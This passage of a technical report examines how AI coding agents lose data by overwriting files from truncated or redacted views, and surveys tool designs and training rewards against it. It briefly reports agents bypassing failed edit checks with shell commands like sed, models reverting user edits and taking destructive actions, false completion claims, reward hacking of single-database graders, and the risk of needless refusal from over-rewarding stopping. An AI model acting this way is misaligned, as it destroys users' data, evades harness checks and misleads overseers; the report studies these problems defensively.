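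OpenClaw saves a "last-known-good" copy of the configuration after each successful start. It doesn't replace this copy with a file that contains a placeholder such as `***` or `[redacted]`. A placeholder can still overwrite the real password in the current configuration, but the password remains in the backup, and a user can restore the backup with a repair command.

| Fault in the submitted copy | What OpenClaw does |
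| --- | --- |
| It comes from an older version of the file | Rejects it because of the base hash |
| It has 50 of 200 list entries, sent with `config.patch` | Rejects it unless the writer confirms the removal |
| It has 50 of 200 list entries, sent with `config.apply` | Blocks it if the file shrinks by more than half |
| It has 150 of 200 list entries, sent with `config.apply` | Accepts it |
| It has `***` as a password | May accept it, but keeps the old backup |

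The third row assumes that the list makes up most of the file. The last row shows why a sentinel should be distinctive. OpenClaw can safely reject or restore `__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__` because nobody would choose it as a password. If a harness masks the same field with its own asterisks, OpenClaw can't restore the value.

### Limiting what the agent can change

Since version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw's agent can change only a few settings through its configuration tool, such as prompts, models and when the agent responds to mentions in group chats. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the earlier version instead had a list of forbidden settings, but developers hadn't added every sensitive setting to it as new ones appeared. An attacker who manipulated the model could therefore have changed how OpenClaw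 ran commands or forwarded credentials.

The change was intended to improve security, but it also reduces accidental losses, because the tool rejects edits to most of the configuration before they reach the gateway. The sentinel and the other checks now matter mainly for people who use the web interface and for other programs that connect to the gateway.

An agent with a shell can still edit the file directly, and the size check covers only writes that OpenClaw makes itself. The gateway watches the file and ignores invalid edits, but a list cut from 200 entries to 50 is still valid. OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks* advises anyone who edits by hand to keep the full configuration, not just the part they wanted to change, but this doesn't help an agent that mistakes its truncated copy for the full one.

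### References in place of secrets

A more thorough remedy is to keep the secret out of the configuration altogether. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* describes references that supported fields can hold instead. For example, the field for an OpenAI key can contain:

```
apiKey: { source: "env", provider: "default", id: "OPENAI_API_KEY" }
```

With this reference, OpenClaw gets the key from an environment variable called `OPENAI_API_KEY`. A reference can also point to a file or to a command that retrieves the secret from a password manager. An agent could read and rewrite this field in full without handling the key, so the field would not need a placeholder.

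OpenClaw still replaces the `id` with its sentinel, which recreates the original problem on a smaller scale. If an agent changed `source` from "env" to "file" and left the sentinel in `id`, restoring the old `id` would produce a reference to a file called OPENAI_API_KEY. Newer code rejects this edit and requires the writer to supply the `id` again.

Saving a configuration can also erase references. OpenClaw lets users write `${OPENAI_API_KEY}` in the configuration file and substitutes the real key when it loads the file. GitHub Advisory Database's *Config writes could persist resolved ${VAR} secrets to disk* (2026) describes a fault in which saving could replace the reference in the file with the real key, exposing the secret. The program had apparently overwritten the file with its converted copy of the configuration, which contained a secret that the original did not.

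References protect a credential only if no plaintext copy remains. OpenClaw warns that an agent with file or shell tools can bypass the redaction by reading a file that still contains the credential. Users who switch to references also have to remove the old plaintext credentials from the configuration and from any other files the agent can open.

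## How should an agent's tools be built to prevent this?

Agents often edit plain files and older services that have few protections, so the agents' tools have to supply those protections. The most valuable step is to have the agent submit only its change and let the tool apply it to the full stored file. If the agent needs to replace a whole file, the tool should first confirm that the agent received all of it. Better notices, reversible placeholders and backups reduce the remaining risk.

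### Truncation notices

Suppose the settings file from the worked example has one value per line, with the port on line 1, the password on line 2 and the 200 addresses after that. A tool that shows only the first 52 lines could end with a poor notice:

```
[output truncated]
```

Or it could end with a good one:

```
PARTIAL VIEW: lines 1-52 of 202. 150 lines not shown.
To read on, call read_file with offset=53.
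The value on line 2 is masked.
```

With the poor notice, the model can't tell whether the missing part is one blank line or 150 addresses. The good notice gives the amount shown, the total and the call that fetches the rest. The earlier experiments with search counts and truncation markers suggest that it helps to include both the total and how to get the rest. Claude Code already does much of this. According to Anthropic, when a file exceeds the limit, Claude Code adds a "PARTIAL view" notice with the amount the model received and how to read more.

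The total has to come from software with the complete data. Claude Code's search tool can count the matches in each file and list only some of the files. Before version 2.1.208, its total covered only the listed files, so a partial list would have looked complete.

A good notice doesn't guarantee that the agent will fetch the rest. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that could save old tool results outside the conversation and let the model recall them. The models rarely recalled them, and accuracy was no better than when the harness discarded the results. The models may not have needed the old results, but the finding is still a reason not to rely on an agent to fetch missing text before it overwrites a file.

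### What each edit format can destroy

| Format | What the model submits | What it can damage outside the intended change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-file write | The entire new file | Anything the view lacked or the model miscopied |
| Search-and-replace | The old text and its replacement | Another passage, if the tool accepts a loose or repeated match |
| Line-numbered patch | A range of lines and the new text | Whatever now occupies those lines, if the file has shifted |

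With search-and-replace, the agent submits the old text, "port: 8080", and the new text, "port: 9090". The tool replaces the old text in the full file and leaves everything else unchanged, including the 150 addresses the agent hasn't seen. Claude Code's Edit tool requires the old text to appear exactly once, unless the agent chooses to replace every occurrence. Replacing every occurrence is risky with a partial view, because if the agent searched for just "8080", it would also change any hidden address that contained those digits.

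Exact matching also protects masked values. If the agent includes the line with the masked password in its search text, the edit fails because the stored file has no asterisks there. But many tools accept loose matches, since models often get spaces and indentation wrong. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an editing tool that tries nine matching methods in turn. One looks for a block with the right first and last lines and, if it finds several, accepts a middle section with a similarity score of only 0.3. A matcher like this could accept the real password as a match for the asterisks, and the edit would then overwrite the password. Loose matching is much safer when it ignores only differences in spacing.

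Line numbers become wrong when the file changes. If someone inserts a comment at the top of the settings file, the port moves to line 2, and a patch aimed at line 1 overwrites the comment. *SWE-Tester* (2026) notes that models also struggle to give precise line numbers. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that independent developers had converged on exact string replacement.

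*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) compared small edits with rewriting a whole section, using 24 short scientific articles with eight different faults each, for 192 repairs. Rewriting the section changed an unrelated line from "12 layers" to "16 layers" in all 192 cases, while one-line edits never did. Yang acknowledges that the repairs were scripted to behave this way. The test therefore shows that a document can still compile after an unrelated fact has changed, but it doesn't measure how often models cause such changes.

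A second test is more informative because a real model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, proposed the edits. The software accepted 75% of them, and the unrelated line survived in 94% of those. Nearly all the rejections happened because the model tried to delete a line by submitting an empty replacement, which the format didn't allow. Telling the model to comment the line out instead raised acceptance to 100%, although the share of accepted edits that fully fixed the fault fell from 94% to 85%.

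In Yang's system, a rejected edit normally leads to a rewrite of the whole section, which brings back the danger that the edit format was meant to avoid. Other tools have similar fallbacks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, reports that an agent called Hermes switches to writing the whole file after three failed matches. In the search-and-replace format that *ChainSWE* (2026) uses, an empty search block means "rewrite the entire file", so an agent that leaves the block empty by mistake could replace everything. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, can't fall back this way because its whole-file tool can create new files but not overwrite existing ones.

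Some evidence favors whole-file writes. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found that they tended to be more stable than search-and-replace or diffs over several rounds of coding. But that result is about the quality of the code, not about text missing from the model's view.

Whole-file writes can also fail because the model's output is too long. If a reply reaches its length limit partway through a file, the incomplete tool call can still look valid, and the tool may save the partial file as if it were complete. Pi, an open-source coding agent, refuses to run any tool call from a reply that was cut off this way.

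### Does a partial read count as reading the file?

Many harnesses refuse to change a file that the agent hasn't read, or that has changed since the agent read it. *Orchestral AI* (2026), which describes a toolkit for building agents, gives examples of the error messages. "File Not Read" includes an instruction to read the file and copy the exact text to be changed. "File Modified Since Read" shows when the file was read and when it was modified, and includes an instruction to read it again.

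These rules prevent edits based on guesses or old copies. Whether they prevent damage from truncated copies depends on what counts as a read. Claude Code's rules for overwriting a file with its Write tool treat some partial reads differently from others:

| What the agent has read | Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older | Newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Refused | Usually allowed |
| The first part, with a "PARTIAL view" notice | Refused | Refused |
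| Some lines, through a command such as `head` or `grep` | Allowed | Allowed |
| The whole file | Allowed | Allowed |

An agent that runs `head -n 52 settings.json` sees only the first 52 of the file's 202 lines, but it can still replace the whole file. If the reading tool had cut the file off at the same line, the write would be refused. Since version 2.1.228, newer models can also replace a file they have never opened, if reading it wouldn't require the user's permission. Before that version, every model had to read the file first.

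Anthropic has also relaxed the rules for the Edit tool, which is easier to defend. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the edit still succeeds as long as the old text matches the current file exactly and unambiguously. The result then includes a note about the other changes so that the agent can reread the file before making edits that depend on them.

An agent's tools should let it replace a passage only if it has seen that passage, and a whole file only if it has seen all of it. A file with a masked password should count as only partly seen, even if every line reached the model. The harness can enforce these rules only if it records what reached the model after truncation and masking.

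An agent's tools also have to enforce the rule in code. According to its description, OpenCode's editing tool returns an error if the model tries to edit an unread file, but *Harness Engineering* found no such check in the code. Even a working check may cover only the editing tools. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) counted 90 cases in runs of Pi in which the editing tool returned an error and a shell command then appeared to write to the same file. In one case, three edits failed with the same error before the agent changed the file with sed.

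Removing the dedicated file tools can save money but weaken these protections. Fan and colleagues found that models good at shell commands worked effectively with only a shell, at substantially lower cost. In their harness, however, the file tools perform the read-before-write check, so removing the tools also removes the check.

### Proxies that swap placeholders for secrets

A row of asterisks has no link to the value it replaced. A proxy can fix this by giving each secret its own placeholder:

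1. The proxy, a program between the agent and the model provider, looks for secrets in each outgoing request.
2. It replaces the database password with a placeholder such as `<PASSWORD_1>` and keeps the real value in a private table.
3. The model works with the placeholder and includes it in its reply.
4. The proxy puts the real password back before the harness runs the tool call.

If the agent then replaces the whole settings file, the password is preserved, but the 150 missing addresses are still lost. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes a proxy of this type that always gives the same value the same placeholder, so the model can tell when two settings share a password. In *Your Coding Agent Doesn't Need Your Secrets*, Hall adds an instruction telling the model to treat placeholders as opaque and reproduce them exactly. Hall says that without this instruction, models may treat a placeholder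 as junk or as a blank to fill in.

The swap fails if the model drops a bracket, changes the number or invents a placeholder. The proxy can then leave the text alone or guess what the model meant. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a system that restores a placeholder only if it matches the private table and passes further checks. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes one that uses realistic false names and tries looser matches when the exact name is missing. Looser matches can corrupt other text. For example, if the false name is "Ashley Wise", a search for "Ashley" alone could also change "Ashley County". The system therefore limits such searches to names it hasn't already restored.

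When an agent writes data, the proxy should require an exact match for each placeholder and block the write if any placeholder is unknown. An unresolved placeholder in a chat reply is only confusing, but in a settings file it overwrites the password.

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how often software could turn placeholders back into the personal data they had replaced. Two small models wrote summaries and reply letters from invented documents containing placeholders. In English, the software restored at least 99% of placeholders over 760 answers. In Russian, it restored only 94.6% of placeholders for names, mainly because it put surnames into the wrong grammatical form. An earlier version of the software had also failed when a model dropped a bracket.

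The English figure is probably the better guide, because passwords don't change form with grammatical case. But even a 99% success rate isn't enough for unattended writes. If a file has 20 secrets and each placeholder independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for agents that edit configuration files, where models mostly copy placeholders instead of working them into sentences.

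Text redaction is not a complete security barrier, so developers should also limit which secrets the agent's tools can reach.

### Checks before and after a write

A dry run shows what a write would change without performing it. Pi previews the differences before an edit runs, and Snowflake's *CoCo CLI agent tools* describes a similar preview. The preview has to compare the proposed write with the full stored file. In the worked example, the bad write differs from the agent's view by only one line, but it would change the port and password in the stored file and delete 150 addresses. The preview can report that the password would change without showing the password.

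The tool can also reject writes that contain known placeholders, such as `***`, `[REDACTED]` and the harness's own truncation notices. It should do this only when the write adds a placeholder that the stored file didn't have. Otherwise, an agent couldn't edit a manual that explains what `[REDACTED]` means.

A limit on how much a write can shrink a file, such as OpenClaw's 50% rule, catches large losses but needs an arbitrary threshold. A harness that records which lines the model received can be more precise and reject any write that deletes a line the model didn't receive. This would prevent the loss of one unseen address as well as the loss of 150, and would still let an agent delete half of a file it had read.

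A validity check on the result is useful for other reasons but doesn't replace these comparisons. Yang's software compiles each edited article and restores the previous version if compilation fails. A settings file with 50 addresses would pass such a check.

After the write, the tool should compare the new file with a copy saved beforehand. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes guidance telling agents to view the modified region immediately after an edit. This takes little work and can reveal a bad replacement, but the agent would see the correct port and miss any damage elsewhere in the file. The tool's success message may be even less useful. *Inside the Scaffold* describes an agent whose editing tool always returned "File is successfully edited", whatever the model had submitted.

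Snapshots help when every other check has failed. OpenCode keeps a separate Git repository for each project and saves the files before and after each step, so a user can undo both the conversation and the file changes. Mistral Vibe saves a checkpoint for each user message. Pi also lets users return to an earlier point in the conversation, but doesn't restore the files.

*Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, where the agent works on a temporary layer over the real files. When the agent finishes, the system refuses to save the changes if any changed file is not on a list declared in advance. This could catch file changes made by stray shell commands as well as by edits, but it wouldn't detect 150 missing addresses in a file that the agent had permission to change. It also doesn't contain the effects of database writes or software installation.

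### AFT-Bench

The best controlled evidence that tool design matters comes from AFT-Bench, which Wang published in July 2026. Each comparison changed only the tool interface and kept the task, system, fault and model the same. Wang ran it with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and judged outcomes by the system's actual state rather than the agent's final message.

| Fault | What the better interface adds | Outcome | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
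| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The action succeeds but the reply is lost | A repeated request has no further effect | Duplicate actions | 56.9 (37.5–76.4) |
| Data or permissions change before the write | Checks at the moment of writing | Unsafe writes | 50.0 (30.6–68.1) |
| A tool reports the wrong outcome | A way to check the actual state | False final claims | 27.8 (18.1–37.5) |

The last row covers false claims of completion, but also claims that a task failed when it had succeeded.

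The effects varied widely between models, which the pooled figures don't show. Checking the actual state reduced false claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT, which already reported outcomes more cautiously. GPT also benefited less from the protection against duplicate actions. Some tool features may matter less as models improve, but the ability to resume an interrupted action raised recovery by 100 points for all three.

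Wang repeated the safety tests on SQLite, a widely used database. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate actions and three unsafe writes, and the better ones produced none. The results are therefore less likely to be an artefact of the simulated systems. However, Wang introduced the faults deliberately, so the figures can't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

The result for unsafe writes applies to stale views, because it comes from testing checks for changed data. The result for duplicate actions applies to operational ambiguity, where the agent can't tell whether its request went through. Neither result applies to redaction or truncation, because none of these tests masked a value or cut a file short. A check for outside changes also wouldn't detect either kind of gap.

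Checking the actual state could help with hidden content only if the check covers that content. For the settings file, the check would have to cover both the port and the 201 values that shouldn't change.

### What the protections cost

Reading a whole file before replacing it uses more tokens. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* tries to reduce this with guidance that agents read each file or region only once, unless the file has changed or they need a part they haven't read. Agents that follow this guidance can still write safely as long as the text is still in the conversation, but compaction may have removed it. Search-and-replace often saves tokens overall, because the model outputs the changed lines instead of the whole file.

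Blocking deletions the user wants is a more serious problem. If a user asks an agent to clear out an old address list, a rule against deleting unseen lines will stop the agent. A general "force" option is a poor solution, because an agent can add it to any call the tool rejects. It would be better to make the agent read the lines before deleting them, or use a separate command that names the list and deletes all of it.

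Approval requests take the user's time, and a user who gets dozens a day will probably stop reading them. There may also be no user to ask. On several paid plans, Claude Code now starts in a mode where a classifier, instead of the user, decides most permission requests. It makes sense to reserve approval requests for writes that would remove or change something the agent couldn't read, and to show the user exactly what would be lost. Changing a port with search-and-replace shouldn't need approval.

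## Can agents be trained to recognise incomplete views?

Agents can probably be trained to recognise an incomplete view, at least when it contains some clue that content is missing. Researchers have trained models to ask for missing facts and to cope with incomplete tool results, and OpenAI has trained coding agents not to undo a user's changes. But nobody seems to have published the obvious combination, in which an agent edits partial copies during training and loses reward for any content it destroys when it saves.

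### What the agent should learn to do

An agent that is about to change a file, record or configuration should:

1. Notice any sign that its copy is incomplete.
2. Fetch the missing content, if the task needs it and the agent has permission.
3. Otherwise make a partial update that leaves the unseen content alone.
4. If no such update is possible, change nothing and tell the user what was missing.

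In the settings-file example, the agent shouldn't try to uncover the password, because somebody hid it on purpose, and it doesn't need the other 150 addresses to change the port. It should go straight to a partial update, and stop only if the one tool it has for saving replaces the whole file.

### Why ordinary training may not teach this

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. A common method called GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward *r* gets an advantage of (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage.

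Suppose a model changes the port in eight attempts, four with search-and-replace and four with a full replacement that destroys 151 values. If the scoring program checks only the port, all eight attempts earn the same reward and have an advantage of zero, so training does not favour the safe method.

*Learning What to Change* (2026) tested an agent that manages study plans and student records. The agent's written content passed in 169 of 180 trials (93.9%), but the stored records were correct in only 92 (51.1%). In 84 trials, the agent violated a rule against side effects. The paper therefore proposes a reward that also checks whether the agent gathered the information it needed before writing and left protected records untouched.

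*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term "collateral damage" for writes the user did not authorize, and argues that checking only whether the agent met its goal can miss them. For incomplete views, authorization has to be defined more narrowly than by file, because the user authorized a write to the settings file but not the deletion of 150 addresses in it.

Training environments may also give agents little practice with missing information. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Act under Noise* that most environments assume clear instructions and reliable tools. Training without missing information can make a model worse at handling it. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only on problems that had an answer. Its score on a standard set of arithmetic problems rose from 83.69 to 93.85, but its score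 for handling problems with a missing fact fell from 22.81 to 8.66.

The leading companies publish little about their training environments, but some of those environments hide earlier information from the model. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. This would teach a model to reread a file before overwriting it only if the reward penalised lost content.

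### OpenAI's simulated user

The closest published example from a major company concerns stale views. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a second model playing a user who made conflicting edits as the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it didn't revert those edits.

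This reward depends partly on content that the agent didn't write and that its task didn't mention, which is also what training for truncated views would need. OpenAI then tested whether its models preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions:

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |

The final step is only 0.01, and the table can't isolate the effect of the training, because the models differ in other ways and there is no version of GPT-5.2-Codex without that training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for the next model. It also mentions new instructions in the Codex command-line program for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding, so OpenAI didn't rely on training alone.

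Progress on this kind of behavior can also reverse. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a personal blog post that quotes OpenAI's June 2026 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive behavior in internal simulations was 0.019%, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI linked this to the model's tendency to assume that anything not explicitly prohibited was allowed. Misjudging what is allowed is different from failing to notice missing information, but a model with this tendency would probably also be quick to save a copy that might be incomplete.

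### Training with faulty tool results

Chen, Cai and colleagues made their training environment less reliable. A separate model altered some of the agent's tool results by cutting them short, replacing them with errors, inserting false information or adding irrelevant detail. It also made some simulated users vague or inconsistent. At most half of the attempts at each task contained such faults, and the researchers made the faults harder to handle only once the agent was doing nearly as well with them as without.

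*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for a model with 560 billion parameters. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning that includes faults:

| Model and test | Ordinary training | Training with faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, retail tasks with faults | 31.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, retail tasks without faults | 46.5 | 47.6 |
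| LongCat, VitaBench with faults | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| LongCat, VitaBench without faults | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| LongCat, Tau2Bench with faults | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| LongCat, Tau2Bench without faults | 87.1 | 88.2 |

The gains are moderate, and the models did no worse on tasks without faults. Results depend on what share of the training attempts contain faults. On food-delivery tasks with faults, Qwen3-8B scored 16.0 after ordinary training, 21.5 after the mixed training, and 13.3 when every training attempt contained faults. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) similarly found that training still worked with occasional tool failures but gave worse results when they were frequent.

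These averages combine truncated results with several other problems, so they don't establish that the models learned to recognise truncation. After training with faults, Qwen3-8B made fewer tool calls on the faulty retail tasks, 11.4 per task instead of 13.9. This may mean that it wasted fewer calls, but a model that had learned to go back for missing text would probably make more.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, study a fault closer to silent loss. In their version of a customer-service environment, a tool could return a normal-looking response with important fields empty. They trained their main model, Qwen3-4B, on 937 tasks and tested it on 402 others. They also wrote prompt notes listing alternative tools and how often the agent had recovered from each kind of fault. The notes included a rule not to guess missing fields and to confirm every required field before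 any irreversible action.

| Method | Tasks completed with faulty tools |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 20.1% |
| Notes in the prompt | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, no notes at test time | 26.4% |
| Reinforcement learning and notes | 40.8% |

The notes helped more than the training, but combining them worked best. For the emptied fields alone, the success rate rose from 20.6% to 29.1% with the notes and to 33.6% with both. Ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO without the notes gave almost no improvement.

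These results may not apply to files, for two reasons. First, the faults were random, so calling the same tool again could return the missing fields. An agent trained this way might learn to repeat the call, which doesn't help if a tool always stops at the same line. Second, the reward gave no credit for stopping correctly when a task had become impossible, because the researchers worried that the agent would learn to give up too early, so they can't claim that it learned when to stop.

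### Training models to ask instead of guessing

Two other projects directly reward stopping or asking, using word problems with a fact removed. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) mixed equal numbers of complete and incomplete mathematics problems. If the model recognised that a problem lacked a fact, it received the fact and could then solve the problem. Spotting the gap had a weight of 0.3 in the reward and solving the problem 0.7. The reward for spotting the gap halved with each turn the model wasted before asking. The model lost 2 points for asking a question about a complete problem.

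The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from recognising 4.6% of incomplete problems to recognising 90.8%. On a mixed set of problems, 96% of those it flagged were incomplete, so it hadn't just learned to flag everything.

Tong and colleagues used a finer scale. Their reward depended on how the model responded to a problem with a missing fact:

| Response | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
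| Gives an answer in terms of the unknown quantity | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact without saying so | −1.0 |

About 30% of the training problems lacked a fact. Qwen3-8B scored 51.73 for handling such problems, compared with 48.72 for a model trained only to say that it didn't know. It learned to decline to answer early in training, but learned more slowly to ask questions and give conditional answers. Training that ends early or rewards refusal too highly could therefore produce an agent that stops instead of asking a question or giving a conditional answer.

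Both results show that models can learn to respond to missing information, but missing information is harder to notice in a file edit. Removing a necessary fact from a mathematics problem makes it unsolvable, so a model that tries to solve it will reach a step that needs that fact. An agent changing the port in a settings file can finish the task without ever needing the 150 addresses missing from its view.

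*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared several ways of training small tool-using agents on examples of what not to do. None of the agents learned to ask which contact the user meant in ambiguous tasks they hadn't trained on. This fits earlier work, cited in the paper, which found that models need positive examples of asking.

### Tracking uncertainty outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, propose leaving the language model as it is and giving the job of tracking uncertainty to a separate program. The program holds a probability for each possible state of the system. After every action it makes two calculations:

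1. It predicts how the action may have changed the system.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to adjust the probabilities for what the agent has just observed.

The model then receives only these probabilities and chooses an action. It doesn't receive the history of earlier actions and observations.

Applied to an address list, the method could work like this. Suppose a tool cuts off 5% of lists, always after 50 entries, and that 1% of complete lists happen to have exactly 50. The agent reads a list and gets 50 entries. The probability that the tool cut the list is now

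0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

If the agent reads the list again with the same tool and gets the same 50 entries, the probability stays at 84%, because the tool would return those entries whether or not they were the full list. A language model might instead treat the second result as confirmation that the list was complete.

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine on two small problems: a simulated network attack and Tiger, a classic puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger before choosing a door. They report that the engine produced better results, more accurate probabilities and more consistent decisions than six alternatives, including one in which the model described its uncertainty in words.

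The engine needs a list of possible states and the probability of each observation in each state. Somebody can write these down for Tiger, but for a company's files they would first have to know how often each tool cuts its output. A developer who knows that could probably add a notice to the tool instead. The mathematical guarantee also fails if the model receives the raw history, but an agent can hardly edit a file without seeing its text. A smaller version seems more practical, in which the harness estimates only how likely each part of a file is to be complete. This would extend the softbot's record of what it knew completely, which allowed only yes or no.

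### A proposed training design

The following design combines parts of this work. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

1. Collect tasks for which the trainer has the full original state, such as settings files, customer records and wiki pages.
2. For each task, prepare one complete view and several lossy ones, using truncation, redaction, conversion and compaction.
3. Vary the wording and position of the notices that mark a loss, and leave them out of some views. Put text such as "[REDACTED]" in some complete files too, so that it doesn't always mean that something is missing.
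4. Vary the tools. The agent should sometimes be able to fetch the rest, sometimes be able to make a partial update, and sometimes have only a full replacement.
5. After each attempt, compare the full stored state with the original, both inside and outside the requested change.

A program with access to the whole file has to make the comparison, since the agent's own tool would hide the damage. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) is a good example to follow. Its scoring program compares the database before and after each trial and never relies on the agent's account. The database includes "canary" rows, whose loss counts as damage unless the task called for it. Before the experiment, the researchers caused known damage to check that the program would detect it. In the settings file, some canaries should be addresses after the point where the agent's view is cut off.

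Each attempt could also run on several hidden versions of the file that produce the same view. Saving a fixed list of 50 addresses would then succeed on a version with exactly 50 and fail on one with 200. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) did something similar for models that write database queries. When the scoring program checked a query on only one database, 54.1% of the tricks that the researchers tried earned full reward. Checking on hidden copies cut this to 1.9%, without rejecting any of 2,847 correct queries. But the stricter reward didn't train a better agent on the kind of tasks used in training.

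### A reward example with numbers

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for setting the correct port. It loses 5 points if its write damages anything else, plus up to 5 more in proportion to how many of the other 201 values it damages. If no safe edit was possible, it earns 0.5 points for stopping and correctly reporting the gap. If a safe edit was possible, it loses 0.2 points for stopping.

| Outcome | Port | Other values | Stopping | Total | Total if only the port counts |
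| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct partial update | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Destructive full replacement | 1 | −5 − 5 × 151/201 | 0 | −7.76 | 1 |
| Justified stop | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Needless stop | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on whether the port is correct, a destructive write scores as high as the correct edit and higher than a justified stop. The fuller reward ranks the correct edit first, the justified stop second and the destructive write last, so an agent that can make a partial update should do so rather than stop.

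The size of the penalty determines how much risk the agent should accept. Suppose it can only replace the whole file, nothing in the view reveals whether it is complete, and the chance that a save would be destructive is *q*. The expected rewards are:

- Save: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−7.76) = 1 − 8.76*q*
- Stop: (1 − *q*) × (−0.2) + *q* × 0.5 = −0.2 + 0.7*q*

Saving has the higher expected reward whenever *q* is below about 13%. That threshold is much too high for valuable data. In the earlier $500 example, asking the user was worthwhile whenever *q* was above 1%. Lowering the threshold to 1% would require scoring the destructive write at about −118.

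Even a large penalty for destructive saves might not work with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the size of the penalty. Suppose half of a group's attempts save and half stop. If saving is destructive, each save gets an advantage of −1 and each stop gets +1, whether the save scored −7.76 or −118. If the file is complete, the signs are reversed. Over many tasks, training would then favor saving as long as fewer than half of these views were incomplete.

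The trainer can avoid this by putting complete and incomplete files with the same view in one group, or by not dividing by the standard deviation. Chen, Cai and colleagues kept training stable by calculating advantages separately for attempts with and without faults. Separating complete from incomplete files in the same way would remove the comparison that the agent needs to learn from.

### Would a model just memorize the markers?

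A model could learn to stop whenever it sees the word "truncated" without learning why. It would then miss incomplete views when a tool used another phrase, and would wrongly refuse to edit a manual about truncation. Varying the truncation notices in the training data and including misleading ones in complete files should make this shortcut less effective. Some incomplete views should also contain only indirect clues, such as a sentence that stops in the middle or a list with fewer items than the count given elsewhere in the file.

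The evidence on whether such training generalizes is mixed. Qiu and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, but the models also got better at noticing missing facts in general-knowledge and common-sense questions. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions. The training didn't include tools that failed while running, but it still closed about 27% of the performance gap on them. Those failures came with clear error messages, though, and the agent could recover just by retrying.

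Other transfers were weaker. The agent that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained on retail tasks improved by only 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks with faults and 1.5 on a separate tool-use test. It improved more when it also received notes written for the new setting. Without further training, an agent trained on truncated settings files probably would not recognise a wiki page that has lost its formatting.

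### Would it become too cautious?

A model rewarded for stopping may stop too often, and users will turn off an agent that questions every edit. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by heavily penalising needless questions and training on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems. Tong and colleagues found that their model handled missing facts best when half of its training problems lacked a fact, but it then did worse on ordinary reasoning, so they reduced the share to 30%.

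These results suggest that trainers can control excessive caution if they measure it. In the proposed design, every lossy task has a complete version, so the trainer would immediately see if the agent began finishing fewer edits on complete views. The trainer should also count how often the agent stops on a lossy view when a partial update would have worked, because stopping can look responsible even when it needlessly leaves the user's request undone.

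### What can training do about loss that leaves no clue?

The proof by Zhao and colleagues implies that no training can help a model tell a complete file from one with a gap that leaves no sign. Training on such cases could do harm. The model would receive opposite rewards for the same behavior, so it could learn only how often its training environment hides something. That frequency may not hold elsewhere, because harnesses differ widely in how often they cut results.

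But the agent often doesn't need to know whether it has seen the whole file. In the reward example, a search-and-replace edit scores 1 either way. Training that includes silent loss could therefore teach the agent to prefer small edits, and to check a file's length with a second tool before replacing it. These habits seem to me the most valuable thing such training could teach, because they don't depend on the agent noticing that anything is missing.

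If the agent has only a full replacement and no way to check, training can't solve the problem. Somebody has to change the tool.

### Do safer tools make training unnecessary?

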